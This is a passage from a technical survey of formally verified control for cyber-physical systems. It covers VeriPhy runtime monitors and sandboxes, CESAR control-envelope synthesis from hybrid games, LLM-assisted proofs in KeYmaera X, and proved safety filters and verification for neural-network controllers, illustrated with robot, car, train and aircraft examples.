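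{ {{?(d ≥ TV); v := ∗; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)} ∪ v := 0}; t := 0; {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T} }∗

Here V is the top speed. If the distance d is at least TV, the robot can drive at any permitted speed until the next decision without touching the obstacle. It may always stop instead. The proof shows that d never becomes negative.

The second stage builds the sandbox, which is itself a program in dL:

1. Read the constants and the first sensor values, and check the theorem's starting conditions.
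2. Get a proposed speed v⁺ from the untrusted controller.
3. Use the proposal if it passes the controller monitor, which requires either v⁺ = 0 or both d ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V. Otherwise use the fallback, which sets the speed to 0.
4. Send the chosen speed to the motors and read the sensors again.
5. Check the plant monitor, which requires 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺). The second condition means that the robot still has room to continue at speed v for the rest of the period.
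6. Return to step 2.

Bohrer and colleagues prove that this sandbox is as safe as the original model. They use three facts: the model allows any action that passes the controller monitor, the safety invariant holds again whenever the plant monitor passes, and the fallback passes the controller monitor whenever the invariant holds.

In the third stage, intervals replace real numbers. The program stores each quantity as two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound, and rounds every calculation outwards. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown. For example, if the bounds on a car's stopping point are 99.9 and 100.1 metres, it is unknown whether the car stops within 100 metres. The sandbox treats "unknown" like "false", so it brakes or raises an alarm. When a number grows too large for 32 bits, its bound becomes infinite instead of wrapping around to a wrong value. Bohrer and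 colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that whenever the interval calculation returns "true" or "false", exact arithmetic gives the same result.

VeriPhy's logic is classical, but the sandbox still needs a safe branch that it can always take, as a CdGL strategy does when a comparison is uncertain. It may therefore use the fallback at any time, even when the proposal was safe.

The fourth stage generates the sandbox in CakeML, a functional programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Six external functions supply the constants, read the sensors, call the untrusted controller, drive the actuators, determine when to stop, and handle a violation. Users write these functions, usually as calls to existing drivers.

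Each of these stages uses the theorem prover best suited to it, so the proofs have to be connected. KeYmaera X exports its safety proof, and a separate checker that Bohrer and colleagues proved sound in Isabelle/HOL checks it again. The sandbox proofs in the paper have on the order of 200,000 steps, and rechecking the robot's proof takes 6.5 seconds.

The end-to-end theorem describes what can happen when the machine code runs:

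- The starting conditions are false, and the program never enters its loop.
- The user or the system stops the loop, and the machine is in a safe state.
- The plant monitor fails, and the program leaves the loop with an error message.
- The program runs out of memory.

The theorem guarantees a safe final state only in the second case, and it assumes that the sensors report exact values, that the external functions meet their specification, and that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory. It also depends on the arithmetic solver that KeYmaera X used, because the checker assumes the arithmetic facts instead of proving them again. The checker is a hand translation from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4, the prover that supports CakeML, and its parser is unverified.

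### A robot in a corridor

Bohrer and colleagues tested the corridor sandbox on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive wheeled robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. Its top speed is 25 centimetres per second. Its laser sensor detects obstacles about 94% of the time, and its readings can be off by up to 3 centimetres. Each control cycle takes between 180 and 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's driver is written in Python.

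The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. One untrusted controller kept a constant speed and stopped in time by itself. A second, faulty one jumped to full speed near the obstacle.

The correct controller never violated the monitor, while the faulty one triggered the fallback. With T = 0.22 seconds and V = 25, the monitor allows the robot to drive on only when it is at least 5.5 centimetres from the obstacle. The robot switched to the fallback at about 4.6 centimetres and stopped about 2.6 centimetres from the obstacle. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and followed when the obstacle moved away.

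In simulation, the researchers disturbed the sensor readings and added an obstacle that moved maliciously. Large disturbances and the malicious obstacle set off the plant monitor, but small disturbances did not. The paper's text reports that the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe, but the caption of the corresponding plot contradicts this, describing these as runs in which the environment caused a collision.

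These tests show that the compiled sandbox is fast and precise enough for a small robot and isn't too cautious to let it approach an obstacle. However, they are single runs, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

### A car that follows waypoints

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) later measured how often the monitors fire. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, they applied VeriPhy to a vehicle that accelerates, brakes and steers along a planned path. The path consists of straight lines and circular arcs between waypoints, each with a minimum and maximum speed.

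No vehicle follows an arc exactly, so the model widens each arc into a band whose size depends on a tolerance ε. The safety theorem states that whenever the vehicle is within ε of its current waypoint, its speed is within the limits. The theorem does not cover collisions, so the planner has to choose waypoints and speeds that keep the vehicle away from obstacles.

The controller monitor resembles the one for the car in the driving game, with a speed limit instead of a full stop. On a straight path, it accepts an acceleration a if the vehicle already respects the maximum speed vₕ and would still do so after time T, or if it has enough room left to slow down:

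vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − vₕ²)/(2B) + ε ≤ distance to the waypoint

On a curve of curvature k, the monitor multiplies the distance needed by (1 + |k|ε)², because the inner edge of the band is shorter than the outer edge. This factor is at most 4. A matching condition ensures that the vehicle can reach the minimum speed in time.

The safety proof took 279 manual interactions in KeYmaera X, and the proof that the vehicle can reach its waypoint within the speed limits took 589. The delay, tolerance and braking strength are symbols in the proofs, so an engineer can adapt the monitor to another vehicle of the same kind by changing their values.

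The second theorem gives a weaker guarantee than a reach-avoid proof in CdGL would. A dL formula of the form ⟨α⟩φ is true if some combination of the choices in α, including how long each control cycle lasts, reaches the goal φ. The theorem therefore shows that the vehicle never enters a state from which it cannot reach the goal. It doesn't provide a strategy that reaches the goal regardless of timing, and the monitor doesn't force the main controller to make progress.

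The tests used AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than the model. Four controllers and an amateur human drove three courses with a tolerance of 1 metre. The "bang-bang" controller steered either hard left or hard right. The other three were proportional-derivative (PD) controllers, tuned for different speeds, which steered more sharply the further the car was from its target position and direction. The table gives each driver's average speed and how often the plant monitor failed.

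| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Large clover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bang-bang | 4.3 m/s, 36.8% | 3.78 m/s, 18.6% | did not finish |
| PD 1 | 6.32 m/s, 8.23% | 3.95 m/s, 3.95% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD 2 | 7.16 m/s, 8.5% | 4.43 m/s, 6.8% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| PD 3 | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 4.69 m/s, 11% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Human | 9.92 m/s, 41.3% | 9.66 m/s, 21.1% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

The controller monitor failed much less often, between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time, so the drivers' decisions were mostly acceptable. Most alarms came from the gap between the model and the simulated physics. Bohrer and colleagues attribute these alarms to the model's simple equations, the bang-bang controller's rough steering, and cars straying from the path at high speed. Among the PD controllers, faster driving on the first two courses also came with more alarms.

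The simulated cars never broke the safety condition. But the paper's conclusion that the formal guarantees apply most of the time holds only for the rectangle and the tight turns. On the clover, the plant monitor failed two thirds of the time for every automatic controller that finished. The cars' safety there was observed in simulation, and the theorem doesn't explain it.

### Starting from a game instead

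VeriPhy takes a hybrid system, so its guarantees are about safety and its model has only one kind of open choice. Bohrer's doctoral thesis, *Practical End-to-End Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), extends this approach to games. According to Bohrer and Platzer, its eighth chapter presents a synthesis tool for Kaisar that works similarly to VeriPhy. WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes follow-up work on VeriPhy that used constructive hybrid games to make execution more robust and support a wider range of models.

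VeriPhy and extraction from Kaisar proofs differ mainly in their starting point. In VeriPhy's input, the controller is a set of permitted actions, and a separate proof script shows that all of them are safe. ModelPlex then derives the checks from the model. A Kaisar proof already contains Angel's strategy as a program and lists the assumptions that Demon must respect. Bohrer and Platzer argue that the constructive logic makes monitors and controllers easier to extract because it gives extraction a direct theoretical basis.

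VeriPhy's independent recheck is harder to reproduce for CdGL because it relies on dL's machine-checked soundness proof, while CdGL's soundness proof exists only on paper.

### Sensor error

VeriPhy's end-to-end theorem assumes exact sensing, but the GoPiGo3's sensor can be wrong by 3 centimetres. The researchers added a safety margin of about 3 centimetres to compensate, which is sensible but not part of the theorem. They note that intervals could in principle represent sensor uncertainty, since the program already stores an upper and a lower bound for each number. In the waypoint experiment, the tolerance ε covers imperfect steering and simplified physics, but the formal guarantee still assumes perfect sensors.

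A better solution is to put the error into the model before proving anything. Mitsch and Platzer do this for the water tank. The controller sees a measured level xₛ that may differ from the true level by up to u. The clock may run slow by a fraction c, and the water may flow in up to d times as fast as the controller intended. The largest safe flow is then

(m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(dT).

For a 10-litre tank with T = 0.2 and a measured level of 9.8, the ideal model allows an inflow of 1 litre per second. If u = 0.05, c = 0.1 and d = 1.2, the limit falls to about 0.56. The monitor then accepts a wider range of measurements, because it allows any that some disturbance within these bounds could explain, but the controller must keep the inflow lower.

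Measurement error likewise makes the car's monitor more conservative. Suppose the speed reading may be off by 0.1 metres per second. If the position reading may also be off by half a metre, the monitor still accepts the acceleration of 1, with a worst-case stopping point of about 99.7. If the position reading may be off by a whole metre, the stopping point could be at 100.2, so the monitor has to reject an acceleration that is probably safe.

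In a hybrid game, Demon can act as the sensor by choosing the measured value within the permitted error. CdGL's players have perfect information, so whoever writes the proof must ensure that Angel's program reads the measured value and not the true one.

### Delay

The models allow a delay of up to T between decisions. The proofs cover every shorter delay as well, and the plant monitor fails if a cycle takes longer than T. To help prevent long cycles, VeriPhy cleans up the program's memory after every round, which makes the running time more predictable.

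Decisions take no time in these models, but a real computer needs time to read its sensors and calculate. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels a metre while its controller takes 0.1 seconds to decide, and the acceleration of 1 leaves a margin of only about 1.1 metres before the goal. An engineer can account for this delay by having the controller base its decision on a prediction of where the car will be when the decision takes effect, but the proof then has to cover that prediction.

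### When the plant monitor reports that the model is wrong

When a controller monitor's check fails, the guarantee still holds because the model still describes the world and the fallback is safe in that model. A failed plant monitor check is more serious because the fallback's proof relies on the same model of the physics, which the check has just shown to be wrong.

The tools respond differently. VeriPhy's program leaves its loop and hands control to the user's code, which may try to recover without any guarantee. In the waypoint simulations, the car braked and then returned to normal driving. A restart brings back the guarantee only if the current state satisfies the theorem's starting conditions and the model is accurate again. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) combines theorem proving with reachability analysis,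 which calculates the states a system could reach, to check short-term and long-term safety together.

Mitsch and Platzer offer a stronger guarantee under an extra assumption. Their prediction monitor checks before each action whether the system would stay within its safety invariant until the next decision, even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a fixed amount. If the real deviation stays within that amount, the system is still safe when a later check detects the deviation, so the fallback can start from a safe state. They explain that some such limit is necessary because sensors take readings only at intervals, and a system that may deviate without limit between readings can become unsafe before any program detects the deviation.

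This limit matters when the road is icy. Suppose the car is again at 80 metres with a speed of 10, and the fallback controller brakes. The model assumes a braking rate of 4, which would stop the car at 92.5 metres. On ice the brakes achieve only 2, so the car stops at 105 metres, five metres past the goal.

The looser plant monitor calculates the stopping point with the assumed rate of 4, and the car passes the check after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. After 2 seconds the car is at 96 metres with a speed of 6, and the calculated stopping point is 100.5. The monitor then raises the alarm, but the car needs another 9 metres to stop. An exact monitor would have detected after half a second that the speed was 9 instead of 8, but that would also have been too late, because the car was already unable to stop in time when braking began.

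Only a more cautious model would have prevented the overshoot. If the proof had assumed a braking rate of 2, the controller monitor would have kept the car below about 8.9 metres per second at the 80-metre mark, and the car would have stopped by the goal even on ice. On a dry road, the same model would make the car slow down earlier than it needs to.

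## Computing control envelopes from games without a hand-written proof

The monitors in the previous section check conditions that a person had to find, such as the car's stopping-point condition. A condition like this is a control envelope, and any controller that respects it is safe. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm, Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements, that computes control envelopes automatically. CESAR works in the classical logic dGL, so its success raises the question of whether a runnable strategy needs constructive logic at all.

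### A sketch with blanks

CESAR's input is a hybrid system in which some conditions are missing. The running example comes from the European Train Control System (ETCS). A train at position x with speed v must stay before g, the end of the track it may use. In each round its controller chooses full throttle or full brakes, and the train then drives for at most T time units:

I → [{ {?G₁; a := A ∪ ?G₂; a := −B}; drive }∗] x < g

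Here "drive" stands for t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}. The engineer supplies the actions, the physics, the safety goal and basic assumptions such as B > 0. CESAR fills in the starting condition I and the guards G₁ and G₂, which determine when each action is allowed. Demon makes all the choices in this system, so the formula covers every controller that obeys the guards.

A solution must make I an invariant that proves the formula, and at least one guard must hold wherever I does. Setting I to ff meets both requirements but is useless, because it never lets the train start. The hard part is finding a permissive solution. Kabra and colleagues prefer the solution with the larger I, and if two solutions have the same I, they prefer the one with the more permissive guards.

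The best solution comes from a game. Remove the guards and give the choice of action to Angel:

I = [{ {a := A ∩ a := −B}; drive }∗] x < g

Demon still decides how long each round lasts and how many rounds there are. The formula is true in exactly the states from which some controller could keep the train safe forever. The best guard for full throttle is then [a := A; drive] I, which holds if one round at full throttle always leads back to a state satisfying I.

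Kabra and colleagues prove that no other solution is better than this one. But a train cannot use it directly, because it would have to evaluate I several times a second, and each evaluation would mean solving a game with an unbounded loop.

### From the game to a formula

A game without loops is easier. CESAR removes its moves one at a time by symbolic execution. An assignment becomes a substitution, Angel's choice becomes "or", and Demon's choice becomes "and". A differential equation with a solution formula becomes a statement about every duration Demon could pick. Quantifier elimination then removes "for every duration" and leaves a combination of polynomial comparisons.

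To get rid of the loop, CESAR refines the game by taking options away from Angel. The simplest refinement makes her pick one action and keep it forever. Full throttle forever is never safe, which leaves braking:

[a := −B; {x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0}] x < g

After time r the train is at x + vr − Br²/2, and Demon can pick any r up to v/B, when the train stops. The position is largest at that moment, so the formula reduces to

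x + v²/(2B) < g.

This is CESAR's answer for I. The guard G₁ requires that the train can still stop before g after a full round at full throttle. Braking is always allowed, so G₂ is true. Apart from the strict inequality, these are the conditions derived by hand for the driving game. CESAR finds them in 14 seconds.

Replacing the loop with a single uninterrupted drive is correct only if repeating the action makes no difference. Kabra and colleagues call this action permanence. An action is permanent if performing it, driving, and performing it again is equivalent to performing it and driving. The assignment a := −B is permanent, but a := a − 1 is not, because the train would brake harder every time Demon ended a round.

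### Fallbacks that change their mind

One action is not always enough. In another example, a robot moves at constant speed V and can go only left or down. It is in a long horizontal corridor that ends in a wall just beyond a side passage leading down. The corridor and passage are both 2R wide. The single-action refinement finds only the positions above or inside the passage, where the robot can go down forever. A robot further to the right has to go left and then turn down.

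CESAR therefore lets Angel change actions a limited number of times. If Iₙ describes the states from which n changes are enough, then

Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ ∨ [step] Iₙ.

In a step, Angel picks a permanent action and a time θ after which she would like to act again. Because Demon controls the length of each round, she is guaranteed a turn only at some time between θ and θ + T. The robot can travel VT in that interval, so the plan works only if VT < 2R. With R = 1 metre and V = 1 metre per second, a controller that runs at least every half second can enter the passage. One that may wait three seconds between runs could drive past it and end up in the dead end.

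The envelope does not store θ, so a controller that follows it has no record of Angel's plan. The controller does not need that record because, if Demon ends a round early, the rest of the plan is itself a valid plan with a shorter delay. Kabra and colleagues use this fact to prove that every Iₙ is a correct invariant for the real system.

If one more change adds no states, further changes won't add any, so CESAR can stop. For the corridor this happens after one change. A benchmark about a power station needs two changes, because the station charges, distributes power until it has met its quota, and then charges indefinitely. For some systems, no finite number of changes is enough. Kabra and colleagues give the example of a car that has to keep a constant speed on a circular track.

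### Checking that the approximation lost nothing

Each refinement makes the game harder for Angel, so the result may leave out states from which she could have won. CESAR checks for this by analyzing the game from Demon's side. Let U be a set of states from which he can force the system into danger. If every state lies in I or U, then I contains every state from which Angel can win, because the two players cannot both win from the same state.

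One way to build U is to start with the unsafe states and repeatedly add the states from which Demon can reach U in one round. Each round lasts at most T time units, so it may take many steps to add the state of a train that is going too fast but is minutes from the end of its track.

For such cases, Kabra and colleagues compare two copies of the system. The first copy always performs one particular action, and the second may perform any. If the first never does worse than the second on some numerical measure of safety, Angel has no reason to try anything else, so it is enough to show that Demon wins against that one action.

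For the train, a suitable measure is the point where it would stop under full braking, x + v²/(2B). Full braking leaves this point unchanged, and full throttle moves it forward. If the point is at or beyond g, the train will reach g even under constant full braking, so Demon wins from every state with x + v²/(2B) ≥ g. CESAR's I leaves out exactly these states, so the train's envelope is optimal.

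### Results on eight benchmarks

Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems, using a laptop and averaging five runs.

| Benchmark | Task | Synthesis | Check in KeYmaera X | Shown optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETCS train | Stop before the end of the permitted track | 14 s | 9 s | Yes |
| Sled | Swerve left or right around a wall | 20 s | 8 s | Yes |
| Intersection | Cross before the light turns red, or stop first | 49 s | 44 s | Yes |
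| Corridor | Turn into a side passage before a dead end | 20 s | 8 s | Yes |
| Coolant | Absorb enough heat by a deadline without discharging too much water | 49 s | 20 s | Yes |
| Power station | Charge and distribute power to meet a quota | 26 s | 17 s | Yes |
| Parachute | Open a parachute in time to land slowly | 46 s | 8 s | No |
| Curvebot | Steer around a point obstacle | 26 s | 9 s | No |

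KeYmaera X confirmed that all eight envelopes are safe. The synthesis was automatic. The researchers did the optimality tests by hand, although they say their heuristic can handle the corridor automatically.

The motion in the last two benchmarks has no polynomial solution, so CESAR uses Pegasus, the invariant generator for KeYmaera X, to find a condition that the motion preserves. This is sound but can be very conservative. Suppose a skydiver must land at less than 8 metres per second, and would eventually fall at 5 with an open parachute and at 50 without one. Opening the parachute at a speed of 6 is safe, because the skydiver then slows towards 5. But CESAR's envelope excludes this state, since it permits opening the parachute only at speeds up to 5. For Curvebot, CESAR finds the largest possible I, which is every position except the obstacle itself. However, its guards forbid a turn whenever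 the obstacle lies on the resulting circle, even if the car could change course long before reaching it.

Quantifier elimination is the main bottleneck, because its worst-case complexity is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. CESAR simplifies its formulas after almost every step, and without this simplification it does not finish the Curvebot benchmark within 20 minutes. CESAR also handles only problems with a safety goal in which the controller picks an action from a finite list and the system then moves for at most T time units.

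### From one template to every game

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* removes the restriction to this template. It handles any dGL game, including games in which Angel has to reach a goal. The new algorithm attaches a condition to every point in the game, and Angel may make any choice that leads to a point whose condition holds. The result is called a subvalue map. Take this game, in which Angel wants x > 0 at the end:

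{ { {v := v + a}∗ ∪ {v := v − 1; a := ∗} }; {x′ = v}ᵈ }×

In each round Angel either adds *a* to the speed as often as she likes, or lowers the speed by 1 and resets *a*. Demon then lets *x* change for as long as he wants.

The algorithm works backwards from the goal. Demon can wait forever, so v must be at least 0 before x starts to change. Angel may therefore take the right branch if x > 0 and v ≥ 1, and the left branch if x > 0 and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0. For loops, the algorithm has to guess a condition. It derives the guess for the inner loop from a simpler game, in which Angel picks a number n ≥ 0 and adds a·n to the speed in one step, and then checks it against the real loop. A further check ensures that Angel always has a permitted move.

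If v = −3 and a = 1, she must go left and repeat the loop at least three times. The map also allows her to repeat it a hundred times or forever. If she repeats it forever, she breaks no condition but never finishes. According to the 2025 preprint of *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, a player who follows such a map always achieves the desired outcome. The abstract of the October 2026 conference version states only that the player never loses.

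The algorithm solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds. One requires endless switching between directions, which CESAR's bounded unrolling cannot provide. Another is a version of the train problem in which the controller reacts to events instead of a clock, with a rule that stops it from winning by interrupting infinitely often. Neither CESAR nor NYCS, which works with concrete numbers instead of symbols such as A and T, could solve any of the five. On CESAR's own benchmarks, the new algorithm was about as fast as CESAR. On 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, it solved 17 and ran out of time on the other eight, while NYCS solved all 25.

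*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* replaces hand-coded guesses with guesses from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5. To prove a theorem, the model proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X runs it, and the model summarises what went wrong before trying again. This loop proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically. When the model received the full history of its attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. Each case study cost about 6 to 16 dollars in total over eight attempts. The model took less than an hour to prove one of the five, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, which had taken an expert three days by hand.

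The model generates candidates for the conditions that are hard to compute, and the solver Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each one, so a wrong candidate can waste time but cannot produce an unsafe envelope. This worked for four case studies at $0.70 to $5.50 each, while the run on the cooling system used up its $10 budget. Without the ability to return to an earlier candidate or call the automatic prover, the method solved two case studies.

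In one of the four, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can add animals, but Demon decides how long it has to wait between opportunities. The differential equations have no convenient solution formula, but the model produced a strategy in which the department tops up both populations to the point where births and deaths balance, after which neither number changes. This envelope is much narrower than CESAR's because the user had asked for that particular strategy. If the department overshoots even slightly, it has no permitted move at its next turn, because it cannot remove animals.

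Other recent work relies more on numerical methods. *A Parametric Model for Near-Optimal Online Synthesis with Robust Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2025) computes controllers while the machine is running, from a game divided into discrete states. *Publications by André Platzer* lists a 2025 pipeline by Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues that leads to proof certificates for control envelopes from zonotopes, which are geometric shapes that can enclose sets of states.

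### Does a runnable strategy need constructive logic?

CESAR seems to undermine the case for CdGL. Its reasoning is classical throughout, yet a computer can evaluate the conditions it produces because they contain only polynomial comparisons. If the measured values are fractions, a program can evaluate every guard exactly, and the proof guarantees that at least one of them holds. The program runs the same way whether or not the proof used the law of excluded middle.

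This answer is good enough for many controllers. The train's envelope works even when the program receives only approximate values, because the program can brake whenever those values are too imprecise to decide.

The coolant benchmark is different. Suppose the plant must absorb 100 units of heat and keep its total discharge below 10 cubic metres. In each round, which lasts up to a second, the pump either stands still or moves 1 cubic metre per second, and each cubic metre absorbs 10 units. The deadline is half a second away. Compare two states:

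| Heat absorbed | Water discharged | Pump on | Pump off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9 | Unsafe: the discharge could reach 10. | Safe: the plant has met its quota. |
| 99.99 | 8.99 | Safe: the plant meets its quota after a thousandth of a second, and the discharge stays below 10. | Unsafe: the deadline could pass first. |

The same holds for any positive difference smaller than 0.01, so the benchmark contains the zero game. Both states belong to the optimal envelope, but no program that reads approximations can always choose correctly within it. VeriPhy's method of using the fallback when a comparison is uncertain does not help, because neither action is safe in both states.

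A CdGL proof could not contain this case distinction. Its author would have to leave a margin, for example by excluding states where the plant is this close to its discharge limit and has not clearly met its quota. The resulting strategy covers slightly fewer states, but a program can execute it in all of them. In a classical development, somebody would notice the problem only when implementing the controller, if at all.

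Constructive logic also allows answers that are not polynomial. Suppose an object's temperature x starts at 1 or more and falls according to x′ = −x, and Angel must set a timer in advance so that x ≤ 1 when it rings. The shortest correct time is ln x, where x is the starting temperature. A CdGL strategy can use ln x directly, because a program can compute it to any precision. An envelope made of polynomial comparisons has to approximate it. "Wait at least x − 1" is always safe, but for x = 100 it requires 99 time units when about 4.6 would be enough. This limitation comes from the form of the envelope, since classical provers can often reason about such motion through invariants, as the forest example shows.

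A final advantage of CdGL is that every proof that Angel wins contains a program, whereas CESAR obtains executable conditions only for a particular class of problems. The program also terminates, because the progress measure for Angel's loops rules out the endless repetition that a subvalue map permits.

These advantages require a person to do work in a CdGL proof that CESAR automates with quantifier elimination, which has no known counterpart in constructive real arithmetic. A CdGL proof also doesn't show how permissive its strategy is. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* notes that earlier constructive methods produce single strategies and have no way to compare how permissive different sets of strategies are. Kaisar's sandbox proof does cover a family of controllers, but its author had to know the envelope beforehand.

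An engineer could use both methods, because the condition I that CESAR computes is the invariant that a Kaisar proof of the same safety property needs. The engineer could reuse the guards almost unchanged when one action is always safe, as with the train. If two guards meet without overlapping, as in the coolant problem, the engineer would have to shrink the envelope until they overlap and then prove that the smaller envelope is still an invariant.

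## Learned controllers behind a proved monitor or fallback

Many recent controllers are neural networks, which compute their output from thousands of numerical weights. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trying actions, scoring the results with a numerical reward, and adjusting the weights to increase that reward. The trained network can perform well on average and still output a bad action in a rare situation.

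A winning strategy from a game can protect such a network without analysis of its weights, because the network can serve as the untrusted controller in a sandbox. The strategy is the fallback, and the monitor accepts a proposal only if the invariant J from the strategy's proof is certain to hold after the round. Kaisar's sandbox proof lets Demon make the proposals, so its theorem covers every network, even an untrained one, under the usual conditions on the physics and the sensors.

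Nobody appears to have used a strategy extracted from a CdGL proof as the monitor or fallback for a learned controller. The published experiments with learned controllers rely on control envelopes proved in dL. Two of these studies also use games, but in classical logics.

### Overriding the network or taking its next choice

When a monitor rejects a proposed action, VeriPhy uses the fallback. A network that picks from a short list of actions usually scores all of them, so a filter can instead take the highest-scoring action the monitor allows. Fulton and Platzer introduced this method in 2018 as justified speculative control. It filters actions only while the observed motion fits the dL model, which a second monitor checks. When the motion stops fitting the model, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe, and the learned controller may choose freely.

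In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tested both methods on a simulated car that follows another car in a single lane. A neural network chooses whether the following car brakes, idles or accelerates. In their dL model, the car in front may change its acceleration at any time, while the following car reacts at least once every T seconds and can count on only part of its maximum braking power.

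The monitor compares the points where the two cars would stop. Suppose both drive at 30 metres per second, the front car can brake at 5 m/s², and the network's car is guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s². The front car needs 90 metres to stop and the network's car needs 112.5, so the gap between them must be more than 22.5 metres. It must be larger if the network's car is not yet braking. The safety theorem rules out a collision however long the trip lasts.

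The researchers trained the network in a simulator called highway-env, where the car in front rarely brakes hard. They tested it 1,000 times behind a car that made an emergency stop. On its own, the network crashed in 996 runs and earned an average reward of 5.44. With either filter it never crashed, and the average reward rose to 16.47. Justified speculative control idled in 6.3% of time steps, while the other filter never idled, because it braked whenever it rejected the network's first choice.

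Several conditions limit this result. Every run started in a state that the invariant covers, and the VeriPhy-style filter was a Python program without VeriPhy's verified compilation. The simulated motion also differed from the dL model so often that justified speculative control, applied strictly, would have been switched off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to widen the check's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

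The networks that came with the case study caused a further problem because their "brake" action lowered a target speed by one step. A car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15. A monitor built on the assumption that braking slows the car would approve this action for the wrong reason, so the researchers trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly.

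### Filtering during training

A filter added only after training does not protect a real machine while it learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that gives the learning agent a list of safe actions at every step, during and after training. The safety rules are written in temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another. Justified speculative control also works in both phases and uses dL to extend the idea to continuous motion.

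These early methods read the exact state from the simulator. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses camera-style images instead. A separately trained detector locates the objects that matter for safety, and a monitor derived from a dL proof checks each proposed action against their positions. If the monitor rejects the action, the system picks a safe one at random. The learning agent still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that depend on objects the detector does not locate.

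They built this method on PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared the two. The table gives medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Final reward: PPO / filtered | Unsafe actions in training: PPO / filtered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect some objects and avoid others | 10.5 / 10.5 | 7,500 / 0 |
| Follow a car at a fixed distance | 529 / 967 | 13,983 / 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 / 0.228 | 3,733 / 0 |
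| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 / −0.225 | 3,819 / 0 |

The filter barely reduced reward in any task and nearly doubled it in the car-following task. In the last task, the agent can gain reward by hitting an obstacle, because the collision removes the obstacle and scatters new messes that the agent can collect. The filter blocks this because its safety condition does not depend on the reward. All four tasks are simple simulations, however, and the last two were hard for both methods.

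Hunt and colleagues also prove that if the learning algorithm converges to the best policy without the filter, it converges to the best safe policy with it. The filter sits outside the agent, so an unsafe proposal during training has the effect of a random safe action. The network may therefore never learn to avoid unsafe proposals, and the filter has to stay in place after training.

### Proving that the network stays inside the envelope

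A third arrangement checks the network before deployment, so that it needs no filter. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method called VerSAILLE for this purpose. It starts from an envelope proved safe in dL and derives one condition for the network:

if the state satisfies the invariant, then the network's action passes the controller monitor.

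In the driving game, in every state from which the car can still stop in time, the network must choose an acceleration that passes the stopping-point condition. If it does, the invariant holds again at the network's next decision and at every later one during the trip. The network verifier doesn't have to simulate the car's motion, because the dL proof already covers it.

Closed-loop tools analyse the network and its environment together over a fixed period. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that, in practice, accumulating approximation errors limit this period to seconds at most. Research on such tools continues with *Closing the Loop* (2026), which concerns networks that control a system over a fixed number of time steps.

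VerSAILLE's condition is hard to check because it contains polynomials, such as the v² in a braking distance, while fast network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore developed a second algorithm, Mosaic, for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of such units divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each one. Mosaic uses this in three steps:

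1. Enclose each curved constraint between straight pieces, and split the problem into linear queries.
2. Let an existing verifier search for regions where the network might break the condition.
3. In each of these regions, replace the network by its linear function and check the original polynomial condition exactly.

The last step removes false alarms caused by the straight pieces. The researchers prove that Mosaic reports a violation exactly when one exists within the given range of inputs and outputs.

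Teuber and colleagues mainly tested networks proposed for ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. These networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, based partly on the previous advice. Each has 270 ReLUs, the most they had verified. A simple way of splitting the condition could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic needed about 19,000.

For an intruding aircraft in level flight, the two cases in which the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend" were proved safe, each in about 20 minutes. The other six cases were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations. In one of them, the network had told the pilot to climb and then reversed the advice, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two proofs do not extend to intruders that are climbing or descending, because a partial search found violations there too.

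The same study verified networks for cruise control and for steering a Zeppelin in the wind. The Zeppelin model is adapted from a game against the wind, but that game was classical and no strategy was extracted from it. The trained Zeppelin controller performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could defeat it.

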